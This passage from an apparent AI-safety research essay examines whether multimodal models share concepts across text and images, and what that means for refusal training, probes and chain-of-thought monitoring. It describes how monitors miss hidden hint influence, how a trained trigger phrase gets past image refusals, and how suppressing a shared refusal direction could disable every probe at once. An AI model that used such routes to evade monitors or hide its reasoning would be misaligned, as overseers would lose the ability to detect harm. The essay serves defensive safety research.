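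A defender of unified concepts can reply that refusing is a learned action, not part of the concept. A receptionist who has learned not to give out home addresses over the phone might still write one down for a visitor, although she has only one concept of an address. In the same way, a model could recognise that a picture would be harmful but have learned to refuse only when answering in words. It could even use a single internal direction for every refusal, yet fail to refuse a request for a picture because the request doesn't activate that direction.

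Developers can test this reply by asking the model whether a requested picture would be harmful, and separately asking it to draw the picture. If it correctly judges the picture harmful but draws it anyway, it can recognise the harm and needs training on when to act on that judgement. If it misses the harm only when the request is for a picture, a weak link between its text and image concepts is more likely. Developers should also measure how well the refusals carry over to unfamiliar requests for text, since training that fails there would probably fail for images too, whether the model's concepts are shared or separate.

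### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train in every modality. Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 117,000 extra examples, either as text or with pictures in place of some words. Before this training, the model scored 23.2 points lower when pictures replaced words. The gap grew to 26.8 points after training on text alone and shrank to 16.7 after training with pictures. The model's accuracy on text did not fall.

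These were ordinary instructions, so the result does not show how much refusals would improve. It does suggest that developers who keep adding safety training in text could widen the difference between modalities. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that later training on a narrow dataset can undo earlier gains, though they infer this mainly from two related models whose scores differed only slightly.

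Training in several modalities takes more work because people have to make or find the pictures and recordings and check that they match the text. For safety training, they may have to look at disturbing material. The benefit may also be limited to the kinds of picture in the training data. Even on Hua and colleagues' own benchmark, most of the loss remained.

Putting the content into words before acting needs no new training. It raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about one point on each of the four parts of REST. Transcribing first raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's accuracy on the equations by 10 points but lowered it on two of the other three parts, and it lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Small's accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 13 points. The extra text also takes time and computing power, and it may omit something important.

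This remedy is weaker for drawing, because a model may be unable to describe from memory something it can draw. Developers could instead have a model inspect the finished picture before the user sees it. This check does not depend on the model's memory in the same way, but the developer pays for the rejected pictures, and a model that misperceives a picture will still let it through.

Testing each modality separately finds failures but does not fix them, and the number of tests grows quickly. Matching items in both directions between every pair of modalities takes six arrangements for three modalities and twelve for four. REST+ needed 21 runs per question, or 22,785 per model, even though it covered only text and still pictures. Developers could save money by testing most heavily where a wrong answer would do the most harm, but they should compare answers item by item, because a model with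 the same refusal rate in two modalities may be refusing different requests in each.

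## What each answer means for monitoring

A model can behave well in tests and still do something harmful later, so developers also monitor models in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. That evidence can include the model's internal states and what the model writes about itself. Both are less reliable if the model's concepts for text and images are separate.

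### A probe trained on text

In the earlier example of the modality gap, each input had one number for its modality (1 for text, −1 for images) and one for the animal (0.5 for a dog, −0.5 for a cat). Suppose developers train a probe to detect dogs using only text, and it learns to flag any input that scores above 0.5:

score = 0.5 × modality + animal

| Input | Score | Flagged? | Score after subtracting each modality's average |
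|---|---|---|---|
| The word "dog" | 1.0 | Yes | 0.5 |
| The word "cat" | 0 | No | −0.5 |
| A photograph of a dog | 0 | No | 0.5 |
| A photograph of a cat | −1.0 | No | −0.5 |

The probe works perfectly on text but misses the dog in the photograph. The modality number is 1 for all text, so it adds the same 0.5 to every score during training, and nothing in the training data shows that it is irrelevant. Subtracting each modality's average removes the modality number, and a threshold of 0 then separates dogs from cats in both modalities.

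The offset could equally make a probe flag every image. A probe that learned −0.5 × modality + animal, with a threshold of −0.5, would also classify both words correctly, with scores of 0 and −1. But it would score the photographs 1 and 0, so it would flag both. Developers can't tell from text alone which mistake to expect.

### Refusing harmful images with a direction found in text

These false alarms have occurred in real models. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) studied the *refusal direction*, which is the difference between a model's average state on harmful requests it refuses and its average state on harmless requests it answers. They calculated it from about 100 written requests of each kind, then asked five models to caption 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. When the state for an image pointed along the refusal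 direction, their method pushed it further that way, so a probe made from text in effect decided which images to refuse.

At first, the states for safe images often pointed along the refusal direction too. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this offset from the average state for images of random colours, which contain nothing harmful, and subtracted it. Eight such images worked almost as well as 128. The table shows the percentages of safe and unsafe images refused, in that order.

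| Model | No intervention | Without centring | With centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 / 18.2 | 4.0 / 26.4 | 1.3 / 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.2 / 97.1 | 7.3 / 68.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 / 11.2 | 63.9 / 72.8 | 10.3 / 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 / 14.2 | 14.8 / 97.9 | 2.2 / 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 / 22.9 | 5.3 / 66.4 | 0.6 / 51.1 |

Molmo2 refused nearly everything without centring. With it, all five models refused far more unsafe images than safe ones, although the method had used no harmful images. This is good evidence that text and images share some representation of harm, or at least of what to refuse. D'Incà and colleagues found that the direction also worked on video, raising refusals of harmful videos from 29 to 88 percent in Qwen3-VL but only from 5 to 12 percent in InternVL.

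The centred method still missed between a fifth and over half of the unsafe images. In four of the models, it also caught fewer of them than the uncentred version did, so part of centring's effect is to make the test stricter. A threshold that suits one set of images may not suit another. Qwen3.5 refused almost none of the safe images, but its accuracy on a standard exam with pictures fell from 51 to 38 percent, which D'Incà and colleagues attribute to unnecessary refusals.

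Steering can also succeed where monitoring would fail. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmful text reliably activates the parts of a model involved in refusing, but risky combinations of image and text often do not. Adding directions derived from harmful text made the models more likely to refuse these combinations. A monitor only reads the model's state, so it would have found little to flag in them.

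### What centring cannot fix

Centring works if the model shifts every image by the same amount. Suppose instead that the model distinguishes dogs from cats in photographs by a third number, which text never uses. A dog photograph might be (−1, 0, 0.5) and a cat photograph (−1, 0, −0.5). The probe trained on text ignores the third number, so it gives both photographs the same score. Subtracting an average moves both scores equally, so no threshold can separate them.

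Often the directions will differ only partly. If the text and image directions for a concept have a cosine similarity of ρ, then:

difference the text probe detects = ρ × difference between the images

For the 65 kinds of object that Lee and colleagues compared in dual encoders, ρ averaged about 0.49. A text probe would therefore pick up only about half of what distinguishes dog photographs from others, while irrelevant differences in lighting or background could affect its score as much as before. To correct this, developers need labelled images to train a separate probe or to learn how one direction maps to the other. A text probe cannot detect a concept that has no counterpart in text.

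The same problem affects features. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and if those are all text, the label describes only what the feature does in text. A feature labelled "weapons" might respond to any metal tool in a photograph, and the feature that responds to photographs of guns might have no label. So if an image activates none of the harm features labelled from text, that is only weak evidence that the image is harmless. Researchers should check each label against pictures without writing in them, and look for features that activate only on images.

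Some vectors that seem unreadable may be readable with a better tool. *LatentLens* (2026) compares the vectors for image patches with those for words in context, rather than with single entries in the model's vocabulary. This made many more patches interpretable than older methods did. But its descriptions are still in words, so it may reveal little about visual details that have no close match in text.

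### What an honest report can leave out

Developers also commonly have one AI system read another's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this is a promising way to notice intent to misbehave, but that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make this kind of oversight possible are weakening.

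Separate concepts would add a problem for monitoring even when a model is honest. Models can often draw things that they cannot describe, so a truthful written report may omit what a model can use visually. Suppose a model has learned from pictures how to draw the security marks on a banknote, but when asked in writing what they look like, it truthfully answers that it can't describe them. A probe for deception should find nothing, because the model is not lying, yet it can still draw the marks. If the model had a single concept of the marks for both text and images, it should be able to describe them when answering honestly.

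Aerni and colleagues showed that a safeguard based on words can miss a visual ability. They trained Janus-Pro to draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units", then trained it to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89 percent of requests that used ordinary words for feet, but only 24 percent of those that used the trained phrase. The unfamiliar wording may explain this gap just as well as the change of modality, because the refusal training never connected the phrase with feet. In either case, a monitor could have caught the feet by checking the finished picture, but not by checking the request.

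A written explanation may also hide which modality the model relied on. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, gave four models geometry and other maths problems shown entirely in an image, then added a misleading text hint, such as that a Stanford professor had chosen answer B. They used only problems that a model usually got right without a hint, so a switch to the hinted answer showed that the text had influenced the model.

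Sánchez Villegas and colleagues had another model read the reasoning and try to detect this influence. Their score combined the share of influenced answers it detected with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one 0.25. The monitor did better on models trained to reason at length when it was told there might be a hint, which those models tended to mention. It did worse on them when it was asked only whether the answer came mainly from the text or the image. Their long, fluent explanations seemed to be about the image even when the models were following the hint.

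A different monitor, GPT-5.4-mini, scored about the same in a smaller check, so a weak monitor was probably not the only cause of the difficulty. In real use, nobody tells the monitor what kind of hint to look for, and the hint may be in the image. One hint, worded as a line of debugging output, had little effect when typed but clearly changed answers when it was part of the image.

Written reasoning can leave things out even when no images are involved. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied how models reason about security flaws and found evidence that the models represented the relevant property internally and used it. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning and had the correct answer to compare it with did no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

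### Reasoning through pictures

Some models use pictures as steps in their reasoning, for example by zooming in on part of a photograph. An overseer can look at these pictures, but they may have little to do with the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, 2025) tested this in two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small details in large images. In one experiment they replaced each zoomed-in crop with the wrong part of the image, and in another they put mistakes into the written reasoning.

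| Model | Change in accuracy with wrong crops | Change with mistakes in the text | Crops that were enough to answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.1 points | −13.1 points | 59% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.6 points | −8.2 points | 41% |
| Model trained to choose better crops | −3.7 points | −17.8 points | 76% |

The models still had the original photograph, so they could have found the detail there without using the crop. The results therefore show only that the crops were a poor guide to what the models used, not that the models ignored visual information. Rewarding a model for choosing small crops that contained the answer made the crops more informative, but wrong crops still mattered much less than mistakes in the text.

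Generated pictures seem to matter more. In *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026), a model asks an image generator for a changed view of a scene, such as one with an obstacle removed, and uses the result to answer a question. When the researchers generated ten pictures and chose the one that best matched the request, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 53 to 59 percent. A quarter of the 120 pictures they checked by hand did not show the requested change. An overseer therefore has to compare the picture with the request, because a model may reason sensibly from a wrong picture.

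### Reasoning through vectors

Other models reason with *latent visual tokens*, vectors that a model feeds back into itself and that are supposed to work like mental images. No one can read these directly. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, replaced them in four models with substitutes such as random noise, zeros or vectors from an unrelated picture. In every model and on both main tests, at least one substitute left accuracy within 2 percentage points of normal. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) similarly found that one of these models did worse with only its latent tokens than when it guessed from the question's text.

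These models' latent tokens may currently contain little hidden information, but that could change with better training. Viveiros and colleagues retrained one model on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, using tokens made from a picture of the rotation. The model solved 86 percent of the puzzles when given the correct tokens, and 26 percent when given noise, which is about the same as guessing. It was still bad at producing the tokens itself, and solved only 33 percent when it had to. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) reports more success. When its model had access to an image only through the latent tokens, it answered 70 percent of questions correctly, compared with 43 percent for a similar model that had not learned to use them.

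If latent reasoning becomes useful, overseers will probably have to rely on probes. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared ways of detecting when small text-only models had followed a hint. Probes on the model's state as it answered worked most consistently, whether the model had reasoned in words or vectors. Translating the vectors back into words worked about as well in maths but not on general questions. Visual reasoning may be even harder to translate, because the vectors could contain details that the model has no words for.

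### Validating a monitor

If concepts are unified, developers can train a probe mostly on text, where examples are plentiful. They still need images to measure the offset, choose a threshold and check that the direction works on both text and images. The harmless examples should include some that resemble harmful ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes with an untested default threshold flagged about a third of harmless written requests that sounded dangerous.

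If concepts are linked, developers need harmful and harmless examples in every modality, and should report missed cases and false alarms separately for each. They should also compare what a model says it knows with what it can draw. Small tests can be misleading. If a monitor catches all n harmful images in a test, the highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

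This is 14 percent for 20 images and 3 percent for 100.

Whichever answer is right, testing text and images separately is not enough. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) studies harmless pictures and captions that become harmful only when combined, so separate monitors for text and images could miss the harm. It also found that detectors trained on labelled examples did much better on similar cases but transferred poorly to other kinds of harm.

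A unified concept also gives a monitor a single point of failure. D'Incà and colleagues cite earlier work showing that suppressing the refusal direction stops a language model from refusing. If developers' probes for text, images and video all read one shared direction, an attacker who suppressed it could disable them all. Further training could also shift the direction by accident. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful acts and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of those acts will get past both (0.1 × 0.1), but if they read the same direction and make the same mistakes, 10 percent will.

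If a model has separate concepts for each modality, the monitors that read them are less likely to fail together. But a second monitor helps only when both modalities contain evidence of the same act, as when a model describes a picture before drawing it. Developers who use a probe to read a shared direction should add a monitor that doesn't rely on that direction, such as a different model that inspects the finished pictures and the actions taken. They should test that model on cases the probe misses, because two models trained on similar data may fail to recognise the same harm.
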